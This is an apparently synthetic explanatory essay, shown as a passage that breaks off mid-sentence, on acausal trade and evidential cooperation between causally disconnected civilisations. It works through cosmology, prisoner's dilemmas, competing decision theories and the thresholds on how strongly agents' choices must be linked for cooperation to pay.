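# Acausal trade between disconnected regions of the universe and the choice of a compromise utility function

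## Trade between agents who can never meet

Acausal trade is a proposed form of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate with, observe or affect one another. Each agent serves the other's goals because it predicts that the other is doing the same. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and the literature mostly concerns civilisations too far apart for any signal ever to pass between them. Its proponents think it could change what altruists on Earth should work on. Others follow the argument but doubt that it has practical consequences for humans.

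Two civilisations, A and B, might live in separate regions of the universe that cannot influence each other. A wants as little suffering as possible in every region, and B wants as much art as possible in every region. Each has 100 units of resources to spend in its own region. Both goals have diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit achieves less than the one before. In this example, a goal gains the square root of the amount spent on it in each region. If A spends everything on relieving suffering and B spends everything on art, each goal gains √100 = 10 in one region and nothing in the other. If each civilisation splits its resources evenly between the two goals, each goal gains √50, about 7.1, in both regions, or 14.1 in total. Each civilisation's goal then gains 41 per cent more, even though neither civilisation will ever see what the other did.

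*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) gives a more lopsided version. A suffering reducer has nearly run out of suffering to reduce nearby, and can add either 1 more unit to its own goal or 100 to the goals of agents elsewhere. An art lover in another region already has plenty of art and is surrounded by suffering she could easily relieve. In both versions, the gains from trade come from diminishing returns. If each unit of resources achieved as much as the last, and both regions were equally good at producing both things, neither agent would gain from splitting resources between the two goals.

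### Regions out of reach

Nothing travels faster than light, and light has had only about 14 billion years to travel since the Big Bang. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* explains that matter beyond a certain distance, called the particle horizon, therefore cannot have influenced us yet. The farthest objects we can see are now about 40 billion light years away, according to Tegmark (2003) in *Parallel Universes*. This distance exceeds 14 billion light years because space kept expanding while their light traveled to us.

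The horizon grows with time, so a galaxy just outside it might still come into view. The most likely cause of permanent separation is the accelerating expansion of the universe. If the acceleration continues, the space between distant regions stretches faster than light can cross it. In 2003, Tegmark thought this was still unsettled. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) states the condition more exactly: if dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, is a true cosmological constant, then the observable universe has a maximum size.

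We can't see past the horizon, so the evidence that anything lies beyond it is indirect, and much of it concerns the curvature of space. Positively curved space closes on itself, like the surface of a ball, and has a finite volume. Flat or negatively curved space is infinite, at least in its simplest form. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) combines data from a telescope in Chile with other surveys and finds space consistent with flatness. If space does close on itself, the paper puts its radius of curvature above 343 billion light years, at 95 per cent confidence. At that limit, the universe would have two or three thousand times the volume of the part we can see. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) likewise reports that most measurements of the later universe show no robust sign of curvature. However, data from the Planck satellite favour a closed universe when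 analysts leave out gravitational lensing measurements, though *New results concerning the curvature of the Universe* (2026) stresses that such results depend on the cosmological model.

A few thousand volumes like ours don't guarantee another civilisation that reasons as we do. The case is stronger if space is infinite, which Tegmark describes as a generic prediction of inflation, the theory that space stretched enormously in its first moments. In such a space, he says, every possible arrangement of matter occurs somewhere. He crudely estimates that the nearest exact copy of any given person is about $10^{10^{29}}$ metres away. Acausal trade only requires agents who reason similarly, who should be far more common than exact copies.

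Physicists have also proposed other kinds of disconnected region: bubbles of space where inflation has ended, perhaps with different physical constants; branches of the quantum wavefunction; and separate mathematical structures. *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016) treats other bubbles as unobservable unless one has collided with ours. In *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, Tegmark (2009) admits that parallel universes remain controversial, and calls them a prediction of certain theories, not a theory in themselves. The case for acausal trade depends little on these exotic kinds, because Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any universe large enough to hold many agents, and ordinary space extending far beyond the horizon would be enough.

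An agent also has to care what happens in places it will never reach. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, has published much of the work on this subject. Its *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, whose title uses an earlier name for the idea, gives the usual argument: suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it, so distance should make no moral difference, even if no information can cross it. Many people disagree, and an agent that cares only about its own surroundings has no reason to take part. Players in a laboratory game receive money from an experimenter, but all A can gain from a trade between regions is that there is less suffering where B lives.

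### What counts as a gain

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. Its scale and zero point are arbitrary, because $au + b$ describes the same preferences as $u$ for any constants $a > 0$ and $b$. In the opening example, A and B each gain 4.1, but they don't necessarily benefit equally, because their units of utility have no common measure.

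Economists use a standard that doesn't require comparing different parties' utilities. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no party can do better without another doing worse. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) adapts an example from Stuart Armstrong that shows how demanding this standard is for agents in separate regions. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total number of units that go to her goal across both regions. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, so $y$ units spent on it in one region give him $\sqrt{2y}$. If each spends resources only on their own goal, Alice gets a utility of 10 and Bob gets $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2.

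Suppose Alice puts 1 unit into Bob's goal and Bob puts 2 into hers. Alice then has 11 and Bob about 3.9, so both have gained. But Bob's goal gets 1 unit in Alice's region and 3 in his own, and if it got 2 in each, Alice would still have 11 and Bob would have 4. As long as both agents serve both goals, the outcome is Pareto optimal only when giving Alice an extra unit of utility would reduce Bob's utility by the same amount in either region.

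Many outcomes pass that test. If both regions put the same amount into Bob's goal, anywhere between 1.25 and 2.5 units, the result is Pareto optimal and Alice and Bob both do better than they would alone. Alice prefers the low end of that range and Bob the high end, and they have to settle on one point without communicating.

### The prisoner's dilemma between regions

Each party has to want to share at all before they can argue over the terms. The table gives the payoffs for the two civilisations in the opening example, with A's payoff first in each cell.

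| | B spends everything on art | B splits its resources |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends everything on relieving suffering** | 10, 10 | 17.1, 7.1 |
| **A splits its resources** | 7.1, 17.1 | 14.1, 14.1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2.9 more by keeping its resources for its own goal, and the same holds for B. If both keep their resources, each gets 10 instead of the 14.1 it would get if both shared. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983) writes in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered it in 1950 and that Albert Tucker named it. By convention, players who share "cooperate" and players who don't "defect".

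On Earth, people escape such dilemmas with contracts, reputations and the threat of retaliation. None of these works between regions, since B can't punish A's defection or even discover it. A can base its decision whether to cooperate only on what it can work out about B by thinking.

### Simulation and similarity

One way to predict whether the other party will cooperate is to model it in detail. Suppose A and B can each accurately simulate the other's decision procedure. Each could then adopt a policy of cooperating if and only if the other does, and each would know that defecting forfeits the other's help. Oesterheld identifies an infinite loop as the main technical difficulty, because to predict B, A must predict what B predicts about A, and so on. Some writers, including CLR, use the term "acausal trade" only for this method.

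A can instead rely on its resemblance to B. If B reasons about such problems much as A does, then A's own decision is evidence of what B decides, and A needs no simulation. This is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). CLR describes one's own choice as standing in for a prediction of every agent who reasons in relevantly the same way. ECL requires far less technology than simulation, but the resemblance must extend to agents whose goals differ from one's own, because agents with identical goals have nothing to trade.

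Treutlein treats ECL as a special case of acausal trade. He thinks that humans might manage ECL, while trade by simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. But he sees "no principled distinction" between the two, because inferring another agent's choice from one's own is trivial only for an exact copy. If agent B is merely similar to agent A, and in a merely similar situation, A has to work out what a somewhat different decision process would conclude while that process tries to work out the same thing about A. What A should expect of B may even depend on how A has committed itself to respond to B. So A cannot settle its beliefs about B before it starts choosing, because it makes part of its choice while forming those beliefs.

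If that is right, CLR's contrast is too sharp, and a rough form of the modelling problem arises again for every party that isn't a copy. Treutlein includes a comment in which an early reader, Max Daniel, connects this point with his scepticism about ECL's practical implications for humans. The two approaches may still differ in practice. A commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections*, an online set of questions and answers, observes that a trader using simulation usually wants to verify that its partner is cooperating, whereas an agent relying on similarity doesn't.

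### How the idea developed

The argument from similarity became widely known through Hofstadter's magazine column of June 1983, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He had written to twenty friends, asking each to choose between cooperating and defecting in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would earn $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would therefore have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected.

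Douglas Hofstadter hoped that the twenty friends he invited to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would cooperate, because he thought equally rational people facing the same problem must reach the same answer. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, though neither influences the other. He called reasoners superrational if they take this into account and rely on one another to do the same. Fourteen of the twenty defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. One of the six had tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector. The result doesn't refute a claim about ideal reasoners, but it suggests that bright friends don't all reason alike.

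Oesterheld traces the basic argument back to papers by Davis in 1977 and Horgan in 1981, and names Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) as the most extensive treatment before his own. Drescher saw that in this kind of cooperation, the one who receives a favour need not be the one who returns it. He also discussed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, but didn't connect it to this kind of cooperation. On the forum LessWrong, a contributor to *Hofstadter's superrationality* identified the core insight of timeless decision theory in the 1983 column. That theory is one of several newer theories of choice that take such resemblances into account. Discussion of acausal trade itself tended to concern superintelligent machines reasoning about each other's decision procedures.

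In 2017 Armstrong modelled the problem as N separate rooms. The agent in room i exists with probability $p_i$, has a utility function $u_i$, and can act only inside its own room, where it may accept a lower $u_i$ to raise another agent's utility. The agents never meet, and may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want. Armstrong kept N finite and counted a deal as fair when both sides gained the same amount on their own scales, which sets aside the problem of comparing utilities. He also ruled out trade "before existence", so an agent owes nothing to goals it might have had but doesn't. He flagged this last assumption because without it acausal trade might collapse into every agent maximising one universal utility function.

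Oesterheld's paper, published in August of the same year, combined Hofstadter's argument with the hypothesis that the universe is very large. He called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), but later writers call it ECL. Treutlein wrote the first version of his report in 2018 and revised it heavily in 2023. He says no earlier work on ECL had a formal game-theoretic model. CLR's *Overview* also lists eight pieces by Lukas Finnveden from 2023 and an explainer by Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred from 2024. CLR no longer counts ECL among its research priorities.

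### What an agent would have to do

Civilisation A's decision in the opening example was easy because it knew that B existed, what B wanted and what terms B would accept. A real agent would first have to decide whether its choice is evidence about anyone else's, and the main decision theories disagree about this. If the answer is yes, it has to identify the agents that the evidence covers and estimate their values, though it can't observe any of them and, in an infinite universe, there may be infinitely many. It then has to combine those values with its own in a compromise utility function, a single weighted sum for every party to maximise in its own region, and find weights that the others would arrive at independently. Only then can it act, using whatever its own region offers. The table shows the loss from a mistake: if A splits its resources and B, for any reason, does not, A ends up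 with 7.1 when it could have had 10.

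## Whether a choice here says anything about choices elsewhere

A should share only if it can infer something about B's decision from its own. The simplest case is one where B is an exact copy of A. The essay *Can you control the past* describes a deterministic AI system that wants money for itself and doesn't care about copies of itself. The authorities make a perfect copy, move it far away, and have the two play a prisoner's dilemma.

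Money can't travel between regions, so the prize must be something else. Suppose each system wants monuments to itself, in either region, and is indifferent to monuments to its copy. Copies normally have nothing to trade, but these two do, because each system's goal refers to that system. Each has 100 units of resources, which it can keep for its own monuments or split evenly between monuments to itself and monuments to its copy. With the same square-root returns as before, the payoffs match those of A and B: 14.1 each if both share and 10 each if both keep. If only one shares, it gets 7.1 and the other gets 17.1.

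### The copy under four decision theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected effects. Let $p$ be the probability that the copy shares. The agent can't affect the copy, so $p$ is the same whichever act the agent is considering:

- Sharing: $14.14p + 7.07(1-p) = 7.07 + 7.07p$
- Keeping: $17.07p + 10(1-p) = 10 + 7.07p$

Keeping is 2.93 better for every value of $p$. Both copies therefore keep, and each gets 10.

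Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. Here the agent considers how likely the copy is to share if the agent shares, and how likely the copy is to share if the agent keeps. Since the two are deterministic and in identical circumstances, these probabilities are 1 and 0. Sharing is then worth 14.1 and keeping 10, so the agent shares. It would still share if the copy were imperfect, as long as the copy had at least a 71 per cent chance of making the same choice.

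MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, write the two rules side by side. For an act $A$ with possible outcomes $O_i$ of value $V(O_i)$:

- Evidential expected value: $\sum_i P(O_i \mid A)\,V(O_i)$
- Causal expected value: $\sum_i P(A \Rightarrow O_i)\,V(O_i)$

The arrow stands for "if I were to do $A$, then $O_i$ would occur". Both formulas use the same values, so the disagreement is only about which probability to use.

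Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, treats a decision as the output of a computation. The agent and its copy run the same computation, so the agent compares a world in which both share with one in which both keep. This again gives 14.1 against 10, but FDT relies on a logical connection between the two acts, where EDT relies on evidence. The difference matters once the other agent is only similar. EDT still needs only a conditional probability, while FDT needs an account of how the outputs of two different computations depend on each other. According to *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a companion to the 2024 explainer on evidential cooperation, nobody has formalised FDT clearly enough to provide one. The FAQ also cites a 2022 argument by Sylvester Kollin that FDT might not recommend the broad cooperation its supporters want from it.

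Under updateless decision theory, an agent should choose the policy that looks best from its standpoint before it learns its own situation. The post that introduced the theory, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats the physical universe as a program that runs the agent as a subroutine. In the monument case, the program runs the subroutine twice, once in each region. Each copy gets 14.1 if the subroutine returns "share" and 10 if it returns "keep".

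So three of the four theories recommend sharing with an exact copy. Updateless agents and EDT agents choose differently when they receive information about the other players. Oesterheld shows this with a twenty-player version of Hofstadter's game, in which cooperating gives every other player \$2 and defecting gives oneself \$5. Each player gets \$38 if all cooperate and \$5 if all defect. As you go to post your answer, a postal worker whose predictions are almost always right tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. You would now get \$2 by cooperating and \$7 by defecting, and your choice no longer gives you evidence about anyone else's. An EDT agent therefore defects. But the postal worker tells everyone something similar, so nearly everyone defects and the prediction comes true. Before hearing the prediction, each player would have wanted to commit to ignoring it, and an updateless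 agent acts as if it had made that commitment.

Updatelessness can be expensive. In another of Oesterheld's cases, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for \$100. On heads, it pays you \$10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The policy of paying is worth \$4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays even when it knows the coin landed tails. Oesterheld favours updatelessness. It also affects whom an agent should count as a party to the bargain.

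### Why standard CDT rejects the trade

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that evidence is left out because a good decision aims at a good outcome, not merely at signs of one. In 1981, David Lewis accused EDT of recommending an irrational policy of managing the news. On this view, a system that shares in order to learn that its copy shares confuses learning about the copy's choice with causing it.

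Many philosophers agree with causal decision theory (CDT). The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave behind a smaller, visible prize. CDT recommends taking both, since your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, about 30 per cent of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 20 per cent favoured taking only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

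A CDT agent will cooperate with copies of itself if it can commit to doing so before it is copied. Suppose it learns today that someone will copy it tonight and make it play against the copies tomorrow. If it can bind itself today, it should commit to cooperating, because that will cause the copies to cooperate too. Oesterheld points out that this doesn't extend to distant civilisations, since they don't descend from any future version of us. He makes a limited exception for branches of the quantum wavefunction. A commenter on *Can you control the past* concludes that a CDT agent can't fully repair itself by adopting a new decision theory, because it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem whenever the prediction came before the change.

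Two philosophers have proposed versions of CDT that do take only the closed box. In 2012 Wolfgang Spohn argued that an agent's model of its situation should include its own beliefs, desires and intentions as causes of its act. If a predictor studies those states, the prediction and the act both result from the agent's deliberation. Roland Poellinger (2013) instead added links to the causal model that carry information but don't represent causal influence. Treutlein lists both versions among the theories that recommend cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs.

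Poellinger's proposal seems to fit separate regions better than Spohn's. Spohn's reasoning is easiest to follow when the prediction results from the agent's own states, but a copy beyond the horizon doesn't result from anything the agent thinks. Poellinger's links avoid this limitation because they carry information without influence, although someone still has to specify when an agent is entitled to draw one.

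### Superrationality and the choice that is already fixed

Hofstadter's argument doesn't depend on any of these theories. If equally rational players must all reach the same answer, either they all cooperate or they all defect. Every player does better if everyone cooperates, so cooperating is the rational answer.

A defender of CDT can accept most of this. She agrees that rational players all do the same thing, but says they all defect. She denies that a player may treat "everyone cooperates" and "everyone defects" as her two options, because a player can choose only her own act. The others have chosen or will choose without her influence, and whatever they choose, the player gets more by defecting.

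Hofstadter thought the word "choose" caused the trouble, because he believed his letter called for working out an answer, as in a division problem. A player who says "I'll cooperate and then everyone will" means that if reasoning leads her to cooperate, it will lead the others to cooperate too, without any claim that she influences them. Oesterheld prefers to rest the argument on similar decision procedures, because no authority will certify that distant agents are rational. With exact deterministic copies, he says, no possible world contains two different answers. The 17.1 that makes keeping look attractive in the monument case therefore can't occur.

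The causalist can answer that the 17.1 measures what the agent would have got if it alone had acted differently, and was never meant as a forecast. So the dispute is over whether that hypothetical case should guide a choice when the agent knows it can't occur.

A case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed challenges CDT. You must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the world's past has already made it certain that you will pick Bet 2. Bet 1 wins \$10 if P is true and loses \$1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins \$1 if P is true and loses \$10 if it is false. You can't affect the past, and Bet 1 pays more whether or not P is true, so Ahmed argues that CDT must recommend it. But anyone who takes Bet 1 shows that P is false and loses \$1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins \$1. Kollin, who presents the case in his part of *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, thinks taking Bet 1 is clearly irrational.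 He adds that James Joyce has questioned whether this is a genuine decision problem, and that Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren have amended CDT to deal with it.

One reader of the FAQ sees no difficulty for CDT. He says that since he has money riding on P, he takes Bet 2 and so "causes" P to be true. In the same comment he rejects the alternatives to CDT, saying that such a theory "basically defies known physics". These positions are hard to combine, because if taking a bet today can count as causing a fact about the distant past, then by the same standard sharing can count as causing a copy to share. EDT makes no unusual physical claim in either case, because it only concerns what the agent should expect after learning what it did.

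Hofstadter's argument also seems to permit cheating. Dennis, one of the players, might decide that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Oesterheld replies that Dennis's reasons for exempting himself would not persuade anyone else. If his reasoning is evidence of anything, it is that other players, such as Dana, are exempting themselves too.

Another objection, from a commenter on *Request for input on multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR)*, is that correlation can't be what matters and the theory needs a measure of how similar two agents are. The commenter imagines CooperateBot, a simple program that always cooperates. Someone who also always cooperates will match it perfectly, yet should obviously defect against it. But EDT already recommends defecting, because CooperateBot will cooperate whatever you do, so your choice is no evidence about its choice and defecting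 leaves you better off. Ahmed makes the general point that EDT depends on what an agent believes conditional on each act, not on how often two things have gone together. The commenter is right, however, that there is no agreed way to derive those conditional beliefs for two agents whose procedures differ.

### What an agent learns if it knows its own motives

The best-known cases against EDT are medical. Yudkowsky's involves chewing gum and throat abscesses. In a study, 90 per cent of gum-chewers and only 10 per cent of other people died of abscesses before the age of 50. A second study finds that a gene both makes people chew gum and makes them vulnerable:

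| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| **Chews gum** | 89% die | 8% die |
| **Doesn't chew** | 99% die | 11% die |

Gum protects people whether or not they have the gene, so they should chew it. But chewing is also evidence of having the gene, so evidential decision theory (EDT) seems to recommend not chewing.

EDT's defenders answer with the "tickle" defence. The gene presumably works by producing a desire for gum. An agent can notice this desire before deciding, and chewing then reveals nothing more about its genes, so EDT recommends chewing. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Simon Huttegger applies this idea to Newcomb's problem. He models deliberation as a process in which agents examine their own beliefs and desires, and argues that a suitable process breaks the link between the act and the state of the world, though he describes his proposal as modest.

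This defence could rule out trade between regions. If introspection removes the evidence that chewing gum gives about a person's genes, it might also remove the evidence that sharing gives about what the copy will do.

In a variant of the monument case, each system's motives fix only its chance of sharing, and an independent random event in each region settles the act. Both systems have the same motives but don't know what they are. The chance of sharing is equally likely to be 90 or 10 per cent. If the agent shares, its motives are probably the generous ones, and the probability that its copy shares is 82 per cent. If it keeps, that probability is 18 per cent. Under EDT, sharing is then worth 12.9 and keeping 11.3. But if the agent first learns by introspection that its chance of sharing is 90 per cent, the copy's chance is also 90 per cent, whatever the agent does. Keeping is now worth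 16.4 and sharing 13.4, so EDT recommends keeping, as CDT does.

This result doesn't apply to the deterministic copies. Their motives fully determine their acts, so an agent that knows its motives but hasn't finished reasoning still doesn't know how the reasoning will come out, and the copy's reasoning will come out the same way. If the agent could infer the outcome from its motives, it would already know both acts and have nothing left to decide. Oesterheld similarly distinguishes a gene, which influences a decision from outside, from two similar decision procedures, which are connected logically because they have the same output. He notes that both Spohn's version of CDT and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommend chewing the gum and cooperating with similar agents.

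Real civilisations presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. Their reasoning may be partly shared and partly shaped by temperament and accident. The more an agent knows about the shared part, the less it will learn about others' choices from its own final choice. An updateless agent can avoid this by deciding to share before it examines itself. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* gives a related reason for making some commitments early: our evidence about other agents' choices may weaken as we learn more.

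Oesterheld also accepts a limit that follows from the gum case. The people in the study chewed gum because they felt like it. Someone who abstains because she has read the study and applied EDT is acting for a reason they didn't have, so her choice is only weak evidence of whether she has the gene. Similarly, an agent that shares because of superrationality learns nothing from its choice about agents who reject superrationality, so cooperating with nineteen people who make fun of the idea would be pointless.

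### Acting without knowing which theory is right

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruist who is too uncertain to settle these questions should usually follow EDT, even if she thinks CDT is far more likely to be correct.

Their main case is a Newcomb problem with lives at stake. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor with 99 per cent accuracy foresaw that you would take only B. Otherwise it is empty. Under EDT, taking only B saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both always saves one more life than taking only B. An agent who has 1 per cent credence in EDT and 99 per cent in CDT, and weights the stakes by those credences, should take both boxes, since 0.088 lives is less than 0.99.

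However, she probably isn't the only one to face such a choice. Suppose 1,025 other agents have similar problems, and her taking only B is evidence that each of them is 1 per cent more likely to do the same. The stakes under EDT rise by a factor of 11.25, to 99 lives. The stakes under CDT don't change, because she has no effect on those agents. The two sides now balance exactly, and with any more such agents she should take only B. The paper describes these assumptions as conservative, given how many people might live in the future. The argument works only if she is altruistic, because someone who cares only about her own cure gains nothing when a stranger saves ten lives.

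In *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality*, Treutlein (2018) offers three arguments of this sort for letting cooperation between regions guide one's actions. We can use the numbers from the opening example to show how one might work. If the only other party is an exact copy, an agent that shares loses 2.9 for certain and gains 7.1 if EDT is right, so a hedging agent shares only if its credence in EDT is above 41 per cent. Now suppose that A faces 1,000 distant art-loving civilisations like B, and that its sharing makes each of them 1 per cent more likely to share. According to EDT, A should expect ten more of them to share, which is worth 70.7 to A's goal. The certain loss is still 2.9, so a credence of just over 4 per cent is enough.

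This wager has an additional weak point that the medical case with the boxes does not. In the medical case, the other agents can all want the same thing, but here A gains only if its choice is evidence about what civilisations with different goals choose.

Both wagers also assume that a rational agent hedges between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues support this with two cases. In one, taking both boxes would gain you a stick of gum according to CDT and lose a million lives according to EDT, so leaving the gum seems right. In the other, a million lives are at stake according to CDT and only the gum according to EDT, so taking both boxes seems right. Someone who always follows a single theory can't agree with both judgements. But hedging needs a rule, and an agent can be uncertain about that rule too, and about the rule for choosing between rules. MacAskill and colleagues call this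 regress a major challenge and leave open whether one ought to hedge at all.

### Comparing stakes across theories

We can only say that more is at stake under EDT than under CDT if the two theories share a common scale. The same problem arises in moral uncertainty, where there is no obvious common scale for a theory of rights and a theory of welfare, for example. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare because they tell an agent how to pursue values it already has, so a life saved has the same value under EDT and CDT.

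The paper considers the objection that this unfairly favors EDT. Total utilitarianism values the sum of welfare, and average utilitarianism values the mean. If one sets their scales equal for a world with one inhabitant, then in a world of $n$ people, a unit of welfare for each person counts $n$ times as much on the total view, which swamps the average view. Some philosophers reject this way of setting the scales for that reason, and EDT seems to swamp CDT in the same way.

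MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case in which you can win money for charity in a Newcomb problem. Your evil twin, whose choice always matches yours, plays for half the sums and gives his winnings to a cause that cancels yours out dollar for dollar. CDT has \$10,000 at stake. EDT would have \$9,600 at stake without the twin, but with him it has only \$4,800. The common scale can therefore favour CDT, so the method doesn't favour EDT in every case. But MacAskill and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, so the example won't satisfy anyone who objects to one theory winning nearly every time.

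A more direct way to block the wager is to give EDT no credence at all. *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer, we should not give it any credence* argues for this using XOR Blackmail. A homeowner who fears that she has termites gets a letter from an honest predictor demanding \$1,000. The predictor sends this letter only if either she has termites or she will pay, but not both. Paying would therefore be evidence that she has no termites, so EDT recommends it, even though paying doesn't affect whether she has them. A commenter replies that this standard might leave no decision theory with any credence, since each gives strange answers in some cases. The author accepts that the verdict rests on intuition, but so do some of the arguments for the wager.

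*ECL potential objections and FAQ* discusses whether the trade amounts to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit determines what one does. It argues that small amounts of influence over many agents aren't a problem if they are largely independent, because some of the agents will almost certainly respond. Doubt about decision theory is different, because it applies to every agent at once. If CDT is the right guide, A has no reason to count any of the ten extra civilisations as a gain from sharing. The FAQ accepts that the objection succeeds against someone nearly certain of CDT who cooperates only because of the wager, though it holds that such certainty is unjustified. With 1,000 art lovers and a 5 per cent credence in EDT, the wager favours sharing, even though A is 95 per cent confident that it would be giving up 2.9 for nothing.

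## How strong the link between choices has to be

The wager with 1,000 art lovers leaves out some of A's potential losses. A universe that contains 1,000 distant art lovers probably also contains many suffering reducers in A's position, and A's choice is evidence about what they choose too. A's goal gains 7.1 whenever an art lover shares, but loses 2.9 whenever another suffering reducer shares, because half of the resources in that reducer's region go to art.

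Suppose there are 1,000 art lovers and 1,000 suffering reducers, and A's sharing raises the chance that each art lover shares by 1 percentage point. If it also raises the chance for each suffering reducer by 1 point, A should expect to gain 70.7 through the art lovers and to lose 29.3 through the suffering reducers and 2.9 in its own region, so sharing is still better. But if it raises the chance for each suffering reducer by 3 points, A should expect to lose 87.9 through them and should not share.

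These percentages measure the link between your choice and another agent's, which is the chance that the other agent cooperates if you do minus the chance that it cooperates if you don't. The link is 100% for an exact copy of you and 0% for an agent whose choice is independent of yours.

### Two agents

With only one other agent, an EDT agent should cooperate if the link times what it would gain from the other's cooperation is greater than what it gives up by cooperating. *Appendix*, a companion to the online post *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives this condition for a player who is unsure whether her opponent is bound to choose as she does. In its main example, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player who cooperates therefore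 gives up 1 and adds 3 to her opponent's payoff, so she should cooperate if the probability that they are bound together is above 1/3. In the game between A and B, the link has to be above 2.9/7.1, or about 0.41.

The threshold doesn't depend on how likely the opponent was to cooperate anyway. This helps A, which doesn't know how generous distant civilisations are. But it holds only if the effects of the two players' choices on each payoff add up. If the lone defector got 5 instead of 4, a player would lose 2 by cooperating with a cooperator and only 1 by cooperating with a defector, and the threshold could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1/2, depending on what the opponent would otherwise do. This complication doesn't arise for agents whose total utility is the sum of what each region contributes.

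### Two types in a large world

Treutlein works through a game in which agents can have the same values or different ones. There are $n$ agents, each in its own region, and each is equally likely to be of type 1 or type 2. An agent's type is its values together with its means of serving its own and others' values. An agent that cooperates gives 2 units of utility to every agent. An agent that defects gives 3 units to every agent of its own type and none to agents of the other type.

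Suppose that agents of the same type always act alike. Let $q$ be the chance that the other type cooperates if I do, and $q'$ the chance that it cooperates if I don't. My expected utility is then:

- Cooperating: $2 + (n-1)(1 + q)$
- Defecting: $3 + (n-1)(1.5 + q')$

The first number in each line is what I produce for myself. Each of the other $n-1$ agents has a one-half chance of being my type, which adds 1 on average if we cooperate and 1.5 if we defect. Otherwise, it gives me 2 if it cooperates, which adds $q$ or $q'$ on average.

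If the two types' choices are perfectly linked, $q$ is 1 and $q'$ is 0. Cooperating yields $2n$ and defecting $3 + 1.5(n-1)$, so cooperation wins only if there are more than three agents. With an imperfect link, cooperation wins if

$$(n-1)(q - q' - 0.5) > 1.$$

| Number of agents | Cooperating, perfect link | Defecting, perfect link | Link between the types must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 (impossible) |
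| 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 (impossible) |
| 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 22 | 18 | 0.60 |
| 101 | 202 | 153 | 0.51 |

(Treutlein introduces his larger case as one with 10 players, but his formulas are those for 11.)

As the number of agents grows, the 1 unit I give up in my own region matters less, but the required link never falls below 0.5 because my choice also determines what everyone of my own type does. If they all cooperate, each of them gives me 2 units instead of 3.

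That floor of 0.5 comes from the assumption that agents of the same type always act alike. If my link to my own type is $\ell_{\text{own}}$ and my link to the other type is $\ell_{\text{other}}$, the condition becomes

$$(n-1)\left(\ell_{\text{other}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\ell_{\text{own}}\right) > 1.$$

Both links can now be tiny if there are enough agents, but an agent's link to those who share its values can't be too much stronger than its link to those who don't. In Treutlein's game, it can be up to twice as strong. With a link of 0.02 to its own type and 0.015 to the other, an agent should cooperate if there are more than 201 agents. With links of 0.02 and 0.009, it should defect however many there are. In the game between A and B, the link to its own type can be up to 2.4 times as strong, because sharing there brings a larger benefit relative to what an agent gives up.

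### How much weight others' goals should get

Oesterheld assumes that there are $n$ agents whose decisions are perfectly linked. Their goals are independent, so that helping one neither helps nor harms another on average. Each agent can produce $b_u$ units of utility for its own goal, or $b_{\text{other}}$ units for each of $k$ agents picked at random. If I help others, all $n$ agents do, and each of them has a $k/n$ chance of picking me. I therefore expect $k$ favours, and helping is better if

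$$k\,b_{\text{other}} > b_u.$$

The number of agents cancels out of the calculation, and my own goal gets no priority. If I can help just one other agent, I should do so whenever I can do more for its goal than for mine. Oesterheld warns that the assumptions are unrealistic and offers the calculation mainly to illustrate how much this kind of cooperation could matter. He adds that many weak links between choices have similar implications to a few perfect ones.

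That last remark is safe only if the links are equally weak. Suppose that a small fraction of the agents share my goal, and that my link to them is stronger than my link to everyone else. The condition is then roughly

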